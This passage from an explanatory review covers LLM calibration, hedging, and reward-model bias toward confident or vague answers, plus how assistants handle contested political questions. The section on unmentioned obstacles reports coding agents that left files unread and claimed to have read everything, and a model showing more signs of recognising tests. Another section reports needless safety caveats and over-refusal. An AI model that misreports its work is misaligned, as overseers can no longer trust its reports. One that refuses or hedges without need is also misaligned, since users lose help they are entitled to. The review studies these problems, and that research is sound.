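In the remaining group, Marvin's wording was accurate throughout, and people made good decisions 97% of the time. Needless hedges harmed decisions more than false confidence did while they lasted, which gives critics of hedging some support. But people recovered almost completely once the needless hedges stopped. After false confidence, they kept making mistakes and began to rely on hedged answers more often, although every hedged answer in their version was wrong. The groups were small and American, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, so the exact percentages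 deserve less weight than the difference in recovery.

The right amount of hedging also depends on the language. Rathi and colleagues found that 59% of the confidence phrases GPT-4o wrote in Japanese were hedges, far more than in English, which matches how Japanese speakers write. Bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more readily in Japanese than when they read the same hedges in English. So a count of hedges can't show whether a model expresses too much doubt unless we also know how readers interpret them.

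### Measuring calibration

Calibration avoids some of this difficulty because it uses numbers. A model is well calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

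$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%). It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 20 right (50%). The gaps are 15 and 10 points, so the ECE is $0.6\times15+0.4\times10=13$ points.

A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence is no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 65 of its 100 answers right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had put 65% on every one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out this weakness and adds that the result depends on how researchers choose the bins. AUROC does measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it would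 not change if a model overstated its confidence by the same amount on every answer.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, or by asking it to state a number. The two measures often disagree, and users normally see only the text.

### What tuning does to calibration

In the best-known early result, OpenAI reported in 2023 that RLHF had worsened GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the base model had been reasonably well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for similar measurements in the public reports on nine later model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. Developers may know how well calibrated their current assistants are, but they mostly don't publish it, so outside researchers have to rely on small open models.

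In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three such models, of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with their base versions. They used MMLU and two easier tests, ARC-Easy (grade-school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They took each model's most probable answer, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. The table gives the base model's result first and the tuned model's second. Accuracy and confidence are percentages, and ECE is in percentage points.

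| Model and test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 33.0 → 8.5 | 8.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 16.6 → 23.7 | 0.5 → 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 24.0 → 15.9 | 7.7 → 11.5 |
| Mistral, ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 76.6 → 93.8 | 10.8 → 11.9 | 8.4 → 10.2 |
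| Mistral, MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 36.6 → 35.4 | 1.2 → 22.3 |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 47.9 → 92.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 | 5.1 → 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5, ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 35.3 → 22.8 | 6.9 → 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 40.8 → 29.8 | 4.4 → 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5, CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 27.4 → 39.0 | 59.1 → 47.0 | 1.6 → 12.7 |

Stated confidence rose in all nine cases, usually by much more than accuracy. In the first row, Llama's stated confidence nearly doubled after tuning, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. Tuning made Llama overconfident but better calibrated, because its stated confidence went from 49.2%, which was 33 points below its accuracy, to 8 points above it.

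Tuning often made the models' stated confidence somewhat more trustworthy, lowering its ECE in six of the nine cases, but it made their hidden probabilities less so. The ECE of the probabilities rose in all nine cases, in some from almost nothing to over 20 points. The starting points were very different, however, and even after tuning, stated confidence was never better calibrated than the probabilities, though the two were equal in Llama's first row.

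That row also shows that the two are only loosely connected. On ARC-Easy, the spread of Llama's probabilities over the possible answers barely changed, and their ECE barely changed either. The model's underlying preferences stayed nearly the same, but it answered differently when asked to give its confidence as a number. A base model may also be bad at that task because it hasn't been trained to answer questions about itself. If so, part of the apparent modesty is noise, and the improvement in stated confidence reflects instruction-following more than self-knowledge.

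The chat format may contribute to the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite their own experiment, in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as the model's output than when the user supplied it. A chat assistant's answers nearly always appear as its own output, so this effect would raise its confidence in ordinary use too.

Proskurina and colleagues also tested whether the rise in confidence comes with a loss of variety. They had each model write five explanations of its answer to each question and measured how much the wording overlapped. The explanations became more alike after tuning in all nine cases. On CommonsenseQA, this held even when the researchers compared only questions where the base and tuned versions chose the same answer and cut the explanations to equal length, though the remaining drop in variety was small.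 The link was less consistent for individual questions. The tuned model was both more certain and more repetitive on between 55% (Llama) and 78% (Mistral) of CommonsenseQA questions. Greater confidence and greater repetition seem to be partly separate effects of the same training.

### Why a model would guess

Training might produce confident guesses because of how benchmarks are scored. On most of them, a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points if it guesses and zero if it admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues, who made this argument in 2025 and again in *Nature* in 2026, conclude that developers who train models to do well on such tests teach them to guess. They propose penalizing confident errors more than admissions of ignorance. If a wrong answer lost a point, as it did for the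 people who played Marvin's game, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would score better than admitting ignorance only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

The same arithmetic applies to RLVR whenever the automatic check gives full reward for a right answer and none for anything else. Because this check needs no human rater, an assistant could learn to guess habitually even if raters were happy to read "I don't know", so the habit is not necessarily the raters' fault.

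The argument explains why models guess, but it is less good at explaining how confident their guesses sound. A test that checks only whether the answer is right would give "Probably Paris" the same mark as "Paris", so it doesn't reward dropping the "probably". The argument also only partly fits how current models behave. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested guessed at most of the incomplete questions, as the argument predicts, but a third of the time they asked for clarification, which would earn nothing on such a test. Something in their training must have rewarded asking, or at least not discouraged it enough.

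### Signs of needless doubt

There is also some evidence of too much doubt on factual questions, though less than there is of too little. The Qwen model in the calibration table was underconfident both before and after tuning, but less so after. On CommonsenseQA, the tuned version was right 82.5% of the time, while its confidence was 39%. If it expressed that confidence in words, it would hedge answers that it usually gets right.

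Sadi and colleagues found hedges in 8.2% of the right answers to clear questions. This is a rough upper limit on needless hedging in those answers, since many of the hedges were probably justified. A model with 70% confidence in an answer should express some doubt, even though it will be right most of the time.

Warnings were far more common than hedges. In the same study, 90.8% of the answers to 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia, included a safety caveat. When the user claimed to be a patient who had just received a prescription, the figure was 99.2%, even though some of the questions were about ladders and grease fires. Claiming to be a physician or a researcher didn't noticeably reduce the caveats. Readers could easily take these caveats for hedging, although a warning about fumes expresses no doubt about the chemistry. The study can't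 show how many of the caveats were unnecessary, because it is hard to explain the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia without writing something that looks like one.

Training a model to express doubt can make it express too much. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tuned models to hedge in line with their actual uncertainty, and their hedges became more faithful overall. But where the training made hedging less faithful, the largest losses came on questions where the model had high confidence and now sounded less decisive than it should. Asking a model to hedge can also make its answers worse. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), an instruction to use words like "may" and "might" in place of definite claims made the answers of a Llama and a Qwen model about 26% worse, although it set no limit on length or detail. The researchers think that tuning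 ties a model's knowledge to an assertive style, so the model retrieves less of that knowledge when it has to write differently. The size of the drop gives this some support, but they infer the mechanism from the models' behaviour.

An informal experiment by one forum user suggests that some chatbots avoid answering even when wrong answers carry no penalty. The user gave several chatbots 20 very hard maths puzzles, awarded one point for each right answer and none for a wrong one, and let them skip up to ten. Skipping could never raise the score, but most of the chatbots skipped two or three. A Llama base model skipped none. The user interprets this as a kind of learned anxiety about being wrong, but the evidence is thin. The experiment included only one base model, which may not have understood that it could skip, and the write-up gives no detailed results. The chatbots may also have treated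 the quiz as one that penalises errors, as many real quizzes with a skip option do. Skipping also loses very little if the puzzles are hard enough. With a 2% chance of success, it lowers the expected score by 0.02 points. Many users would rather a chatbot openly skip a puzzle than give a proof that is almost certainly wrong.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that call for a letter, a number or a short fact. Complaints about hedging often concern longer answers, like the one about the cannonball and the pumpkin, which leave more room for qualifications and have no answer key to show which were needed. A model could be too sure of the capital of Mauritania and still list so many unknown factors that a sensible prediction is hard to find.

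### Obstacles that go unmentioned

Assistants now do much of their work as agents, which carry out long tasks and then report on them. In these reports, the doubt a user most needs to see is usually a statement that something went wrong, such as a file the agent couldn't find, rather than a "perhaps". In November 2026, OpenAI found that in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

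The models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, so this was a specific fault, not a general decline. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and argues that such tests will become more misleading over time. If he is right, the omissions could be more common in ordinary use than in the tests.

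The problem extends beyond OpenAI. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents, and compared the final reports with logs of what the agents had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some of the files unread. In about four out of five of those, it didn't tell the user, and often it claimed to have read everything. In these runs, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file.

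Neither result compares an agent with its base model, which couldn't do the work anyway, so they can't show that tuning on human ratings is the cause. A reward for finishing the task could have the same effect if the grader reads the report but doesn't check the log.

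## Do raters reward vague answers or confident ones?

If assistants seldom express doubt on factual questions, the ratings they learn from may be discouraging it. Those ratings come from people, from reward models trained on people's choices, and from AI judges. An AI judge is an ordinary language model that developers prompt to grade or compare answers, because human raters are slow and expensive. People penalize hedging much less than most reward models and AI judges do.

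### The penalty for hedges

Zhou and colleagues, who ran the game with Marvin, also tested a public reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They gave it questions about capital cities, each paired with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones -1.86. The 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings means the model predicts that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

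These scores fit the way assistants use hedges. By default, assistants mostly answer plainly, and plain wording scores best. When a prompt asks how certain they are, they have to choose between emphasis and a hedge, and emphasis scores 2.7 points higher. But the match is only suggestive, because the companies that made those assistants trained them with their own reward models.

The human ratings behind the OpenAssistant model show a much smaller bias. Zhou and colleagues searched its training data and found hedges in 5.02% of the answers that lost a comparison and 4.47% of those that won. A hedged answer therefore won about 47% of the time. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in losing answers (2.95%) than in winning ones (2.72%). The researchers conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, but the counts don't show whether raters disliked the hedge or the answer itself.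 Hedged answers are wrong more often, so some probably lost because they were wrong.

Even a slight bias can have a large effect after training. The formula given earlier for sycophancy applies to any feature that a reward model consistently scores lower. Suppose raters choose the hedged answer 47% of the time when two answers differ in nothing else. A reward model that copied them exactly would score the hedged answer about 0.12 points lower. With a KL penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, ideal RLHF would multiply the odds of hedging by

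$$e^{-0.12/0.1}\approx 0.30,$$

and a model that used to hedge 20% of its answers would hedge only 7% of them.

*One Bias After Another* retested the OpenAssistant model along with four newer reward models, this time with complete answers. The researchers compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions with known answers. They argue that a good reward model should score a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five models instead scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the researchers hedged only the right answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average, so training on these scores would sometimes reward a plain wrong answer over a hedged right one.

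This bias was fairly easy to reduce. The researchers took the difference between a reward model's average internal activity over hedged answers and over plain ones, and treated it as the model's representation of hedging. They then subtracted that component from the activity before the model computed its score. Afterwards, the reward models scored plain wording higher on questions where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had ranked them wrongly. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

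So the reward models had some information about their own reliability, but the penalty for hedging had masked it. The researchers didn't train a language model with the repaired scores, so they don't know whether it would hedge more sensibly.

### Human raters and AI judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) compares people and AI judges on the same kind of task. The researchers took answers that people had already marked right or wrong and added hedges or emphatic phrases without changing the content. The judges then marked each answer against a reference answer. The table shows how often three of the AI judges accepted right answers written by GPT-4.

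| AI judge | Original wording | With hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Four of the five AI judges in the study accepted fewer right answers when the answers contained hedges. GPT-4-turbo was the exception. Hedges hardly affected human judges, whose verdicts on a sample of right and wrong answers were correct 87.3% of the time with the original wording and 87.0% with hedges.

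The human test had only nine people and 100 answers. It is also easy to ignore wording when checking an answer against a key, while picking the better of two answers leaves more room for taste. When Llama-3-70B had to pick between two answers, it chose GPT-4o's over those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, Llama-3-70B chose them only 22.8% of the time. The study did not run this comparison with human raters.

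*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examined which answers people choose when they have no answer key. It used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. An AI model labelled which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. The study then measured how well the labels matched the votes, on a scale from -1 to 1 where zero means no relationship.

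Voters mildly favoured answers with more confident statements (correlation 0.10). They slightly disfavoured answers that admitted more limits or uncertainty (-0.05) or had a more avoidant tone (-0.07). Length (0.16) and structured formatting (0.17) correlated more strongly with winning. These are only correlations, and a confident answer may also have been a better one.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found even less dislike of caution. They analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people scored 29,347 answers from 21 models from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote them. An increase of one standard deviation in cautious phrases changed the score by only 0.05 points. The same increase in refusals and disclaimers, such as a reminder that the writer is an AI, lowered it by 2.14 points,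 so people seem to dislike refusals more than caveats.

People may still decline to act on a hedged answer, even if they would rate it highly. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an automatic system added hedges to an AI partner's contributions and mistakenly hedged some correct ones. People accepted those correct contributions 49% of the time, compared with 87% without hedges. Across all correct contributions, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. The result resembles that of the game with Marvin, where people mostly looked up hedged answers, and it concerns reliance more than approval.

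### The reward for vagueness

A vague answer makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones. It can do so without hedging, as these invented examples show.

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "Regular exercise lowers blood pressure." | "I'm not sure, but I think regular exercise lowers blood pressure." |
| Vague | "Exercise supports health in many ways." | "Exercise may support health in some ways." |

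A penalty for hedges makes a model hedge less, but it does nothing to keep the model's answers specific. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favour vague answers.

Vague and specific answers in existing data differ in many other ways, so the researchers generated their own pairs. GPT-4o answered a question, then rewrote its answer as a broad overview that "sounds comprehensive" but explains nothing in detail. It then rewrote the overview to be concrete again, going deeper into the most relevant point at about the same length. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so the reward model couldn't score one higher merely because it hadn't been rewritten.

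The study reports two measures. Skew is the percentage of pairs in which the model scores the vague version higher. Miscalibration is the percentage in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people. (This is unrelated to calibration in the sense of how well confidence matches accuracy.) Both measures are necessary. If a model chooses the vague answer in 60 of 100 pairs and people choose it in 40, the skew is 60%, but the miscalibration could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on how many of those pairs are the same.

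The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On average, the models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs and differed from the human majority in more than half, which is worse than chance. Three AI judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also chose vague answers more often than people did.

One question was how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The concrete answer described the shift to particular kinds of language model and how researchers can train them on ambiguous dialogues. The vague answer called the subject "multifaceted" and had headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Prospective Trajectories". People preferred the concrete answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

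That example also shows a weakness in the design, because the vague answer has eight labelled headings while the concrete one is prose. In a separate test of formatting, the same reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for headings.

The human ratings also have a weakness. Most of the questions were about language-processing research, which ordinary raters would struggle to judge, so three of the researchers rated these pairs themselves. They knew what the study was about, and experts may have less patience with a broad overview. The result shows that reward models' scores differ from these experts' ratings, but the general public might like the vague answers more than the experts did.

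Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements avoid penalties because they are harder to prove wrong, though their study doesn't test this explanation directly. If each specific claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten independent claims has a $1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$ chance of containing at least one error for a rater to find. A vague answer such as "Exercise supports health in many ways" has no specific claim for the rater to check.

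The paper shows reward models amplifying weak patterns in their training data. On average, the models favored the five features tested (vagueness, length, structure, jargon and flattery), while people, if anything, slightly disliked them. The features' average correlation with the models' choices was 0.36, compared with -0.12 for people's choices on the same pairs of responses.

### Repairing the reward models

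To correct the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterexamples to the training data. They took existing pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to make it vague. Each new pair taught the reward model to score the original winner above the vague answer. They made 1,000 such pairs for vagueness and similar sets for the other features, then trained the reward models further.

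Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's roughly halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. The change for length was 3.4 points, well within the statistical uncertainty. Miscalibration rose slightly for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers attribute these rises to overcorrection, since the original models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did.

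GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing, following the same instructions, so the reward models' success on vagueness may come partly from learning to recognise GPT-4o's particular style. The experiment also didn't test whether an assistant trained with the repaired scores would give more specific answers.

### Image descriptions and rewarded hedges

Preference training can also reward hedging. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, on an AI judge's preferences. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that contained at least one hedge on three tests of whether a model invents things that aren't in the picture.

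| Test | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | 77% | 100% |
| AMBER | 79% | 98% |
| MMHal-Bench | 11% | 55% |

The judge's preferences were already biased toward hedging. In pairs of similar length, the preferred answers had 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. When the researchers instead chose the preferred answers by how well the image supported them, the ratio was only 1.02. So the extra hedges came from the judge's choices, and not simply because better-supported answers contain more of them.

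The researchers also added hedges and padding to 96 answers. For example, they changed "No one is sitting on the bench" to "no one appears to be sitting on the bench" and put a stock introduction and a sentence of filler around it. Three recent AI judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, each gave the edited answers significantly higher average scores. Because the edits combined hedges with padding, the experiment can't show how much the hedges contributed.

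The increase in hedging words after DPO is large, but the count includes words such as "suggesting" and "slightly", and it doesn't adjust for the length of the trained model's answers. For example, "suggesting" in "The man is carrying an umbrella, suggesting rain" introduces a guess about rain and doesn't really hedge the claim about the umbrella. Still, "appears to" alone roughly doubled on AMBER, from 649 uses to 1,252.

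A judge probably rewards hedges here but penalises them in factual answers because here it is checking for invented objects. When the picture has no dog, "there appears to be a dog" is less plainly false than "there is a dog". *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, discourages this kind of hedging with a penalty. Each hedge beyond an allowance that grows with the caption's length cuts the reward by about 10%, and five extra hedges cut it by 39%. The penalty shows that the developers took the risk seriously, but not how often such hedging occurs.

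### What raters are asked to reward

How raters treat hedges also depends on their instructions. OpenAI asked its contractors to reward epistemic humility, which may have encouraged InstructGPT's hedging, and developers now give similar instructions to AI judges. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, instructs its judge to assess whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness, treating "probably" as a sign of doubt and the absence of any sign of doubt as confidence.

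*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar scale from 1 to 5. An entirely wrong answer gets 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is not, while "I don't know" gets 3. If a confident right answer gets 5, a confident guess with a chance $p$ of being right averages $5p+1(1-p)=1+4p$. That beats "I don't know" only when $p$ is above 50%, the same threshold as in a test that takes away a point for each error.

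Such a scale removes the incentive to bluff only if the judge can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, the judge may score answers by how confident they sound, which could bring back the penalty for hedging.

### Answers that sound sure and say little

Together, a penalty for hedges and a reward for vagueness would produce answers that sound certain but commit to very little, like those in the bottom left of the table about exercise. The PRISM ratings suggest that people may sometimes encourage such answers too. Chen and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in length raised an answer's score by 5.56 points, the largest effect of any feature they measured. People also judged longer answers to be more factual and informative. The density of numbers and names, a rough measure of specific detail, was almost unrelated to how factual an answer seemed.

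But people don't always reward empty answers. The Chatbot Arena voters favoured confidence, but they also favoured answers with more examples (0.10) and greater factual accuracy (0.11), and disfavoured avoidant ones. When the human experts in the vagueness test disagreed with the reward models, they usually preferred the concrete answer. The explanation therefore fits the reward models better than the raters they imitate.

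None of these studies trained a text assistant on a reward that favours vagueness and then measured how specific its answers became. The image experiment did train a model on a judge's preferences, but that model hedged more. A penalty for hedges also doesn't explain InstructGPT's answer about the cannonball, which expressed plenty of doubt. The reward signal is a plausible cause of confident, empty prose, but nobody has yet measured how much of it the signal causes.

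### Ratings that are not settled preferences

All of this assumes that a rating reflects what the rater prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that it often doesn't. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and often form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

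Their evidence includes PRISM, where some people unknowingly rated the same material more than once. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the assistant offered to help. The researchers collected 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as reflecting no real preference and 14 as reflecting preferences the person constructed at the time. These were cases of known inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. Among all the closely matching pairs they found in PRISM, about 20% had scores that differed by at least 15 points.

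Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of raters' inconsistency leans in one direction, so it doesn't average out over many ratings as random inconsistency would. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

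Ratings also contain some information about what people prefer. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, which is consistent with a lasting preference.

Developers already discard some contested ratings, but mainly when raters disagree with one another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset with three to five ratings per comparison, excludes cases where the three closest ratings differ by more than two points, on the grounds that such a gap suggests the task was too subjective or raters missed something. This filter can't detect one person changing their mind, and it removes some of the questions on which guidance would most help a reward model.

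Inconsistent ratings are a particular problem for non-committal answers. One PRISM participant saw the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" twice, and scored it 87 one time and 54 the other. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the reply could seem suitably balanced or evasive. If raters switch between those readings, a few words about balance or directness in their instructions could decide which kind of answer the model learns to give.

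## Why do assistants avoid taking sides on contested questions?

A non-committal answer to a factual question usually fails the user, who wanted the right answer. But many questions about politics, morals and taste have no answer that is simply correct, and developers often want their models to stay neutral on them, so some of the hedging that critics dislike is deliberate.

An assistant can avoid taking sides in several ways. Suppose a user asks whether their city should ban cars from its centre.

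| Type of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusing | "I can't discuss political topics." |
| Surveying views | "Supporters expect cleaner air and safer streets. Opponents expect shops to lose trade and disabled people to struggle." |
| Staying vague | "Transport policy is complex, and every city has to balance many important needs." |

The survey gives the user some arguments to weigh. The vague answer would fit any city and almost any policy, but it looks enough like a reply that the user may not notice how little it contains. A rule against refusals could therefore make matters worse if the model gives vague answers instead.

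### From refusals to explained objections

Researchers at Anthropic encountered evasive answers early. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues collected two kinds of ratings. In some conversations, contractors asked for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. In others, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, so that training could make such answers less likely.

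The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Replying "I can't help with that" doesn't help the user, but it is almost never harmful, so a model could score well on harmlessness without learning anything subtler. Some early versions with too much harmlessness training recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user sounded dissatisfied.

Later that year, many of the same researchers tried to train a model that was harmless without being evasive. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), they acknowledged that their contractors had often rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They replaced the contractors' harmlessness ratings with judgements from an AI model that followed a list of written principles, and aimed for answers that explained why the model objected to a request. The new model was rarely evasive, but with too much training it became preachy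 and added stock reassurances.

Both papers deal mainly with dangerous or offensive requests. A question about abortion or tax isn't dangerous in that way, but a model that has learned to refuse sensitive-sounding requests could easily refuse those questions too.

### What developers ask for now

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, sets different rules for different kinds of question (OpenAI, 2025). On factual questions, the model should favour the position with the strongest scientific support. On matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the user's preference. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, norms and differing views without taking a stance, but it should clearly say that slavery and genocide are wrong.

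According to OpenAI's sample answers, a model asked whether to adopt a dog or go to a breeder should give the advantages of each. OpenAI rejects an answer that recommends adoption because its moralising tone might put off people with good reasons to choose a breeder. But it also rejects false neutrality. The approved answer to "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" is "Yes, of course they should!", and a reply about "many differing perspectives" breaks the rules.

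OpenAI also tells its models not to avoid a topic just because it is controversial, and calls such a refusal "itself a form of agenda". In one of its examples, a model asked about Tiananmen Square violates this rule if it refuses to answer, or if it replies vaguely about the square's cultural and historical significance and leaves out the 1989 massacre.

Neutrality is only the default. A user can request a one-sided argument for limiting buildings to three storeys, and a developer can have the model oppose affirmative action outright. OpenAI has also become more permissive about persuasion. Its *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the original defaults, but under the 2025 rules, a user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" should get an argument for taxes.

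Under OpenAI's separate rules on hedging, the model should express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models fail to follow a nearly identical order. When a user asks for an opinion, however, the model should present its reply as subjective instead of uncertain. This makes sense, because "I'm not sure" suggests that there is a fact to find out.

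Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a similar default for the Claude models, which should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Anthropic applies this mainly to questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and warns against false balance elsewhere. It also discourages deliberate vagueness and needless caveats.

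OpenAI and Anthropic differ somewhat on candour. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, OpenAI accepts a reply that begins "I don't have any opinions on that". Anthropic lets Claude decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic's approach is more candid if a model has anything like a political leaning, but could mislead users if it doesn't.

Even good rules can allow poor answers. OpenAI's approved reply on raising taxes for the wealthy surveys different views, including opponents' view that this "could discourage investment", but gives no indication of how large the effect might be. The size of the effect is a largely factual question, and a reader who wanted to decide would need to know it.

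It can also be hard to tell which questions are contested. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* approves of OpenAI's sample answer to "Do Black lives matter?", an unequivocal yes, but objects to how the model handles the follow-up "Don't all lives matter?" Both questions are easy to answer literally, but they are also political slogans, and people who ask them may want to know where the model stands on the politics.

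### The developers' own tests

In late 2025 both companies published tests of political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on thousands of prompts. Each pair of prompts requested the same kind of help, but from opposing political viewpoints, and an AI judge checked whether the model helped both equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Anthropic trains Claude towards this same standard of even-handedness, so Claude's good score is unsurprising.

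A model can also be even-handed without being useful. Under this kind of grading, refusing both sides is as consistent as helping both, so a model that refused every political request would get a perfect score. To catch this, evaluators need to measure refusals and hedging separately.

OpenAI's test used about 500 questions based on US party platforms and culturally prominent issues, according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. Each topic had five versions with different political slants, including emotionally provocative ones. OpenAI looked for answers in which the model expressed personal political opinions, amplified the user's emotional language or covered only one side. The article criticises OpenAI for never defining bias and argues that the test is more about the model's behaviour than its objectivity. These behaviours do matter, but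 the criticism is reasonable because a model could pass by avoiding all three and still give a poor account of the evidence.

The article also notes that in July 2025 the Trump administration barred "woke" AI from federal contracts and demanded "ideological neutrality" from the systems the government buys. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to look neutral, whatever they think about users' autonomy.

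### Arguing for and against

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, applied Anthropic's grading method to 11 models from nine developers. They asked each model, in 16 languages, to write in support of a position on each of 14 topics and to write against it. For example, they asked for a news article about climate change that supported environmental policies. An AI judge then graded 12,318 pairs of answers.

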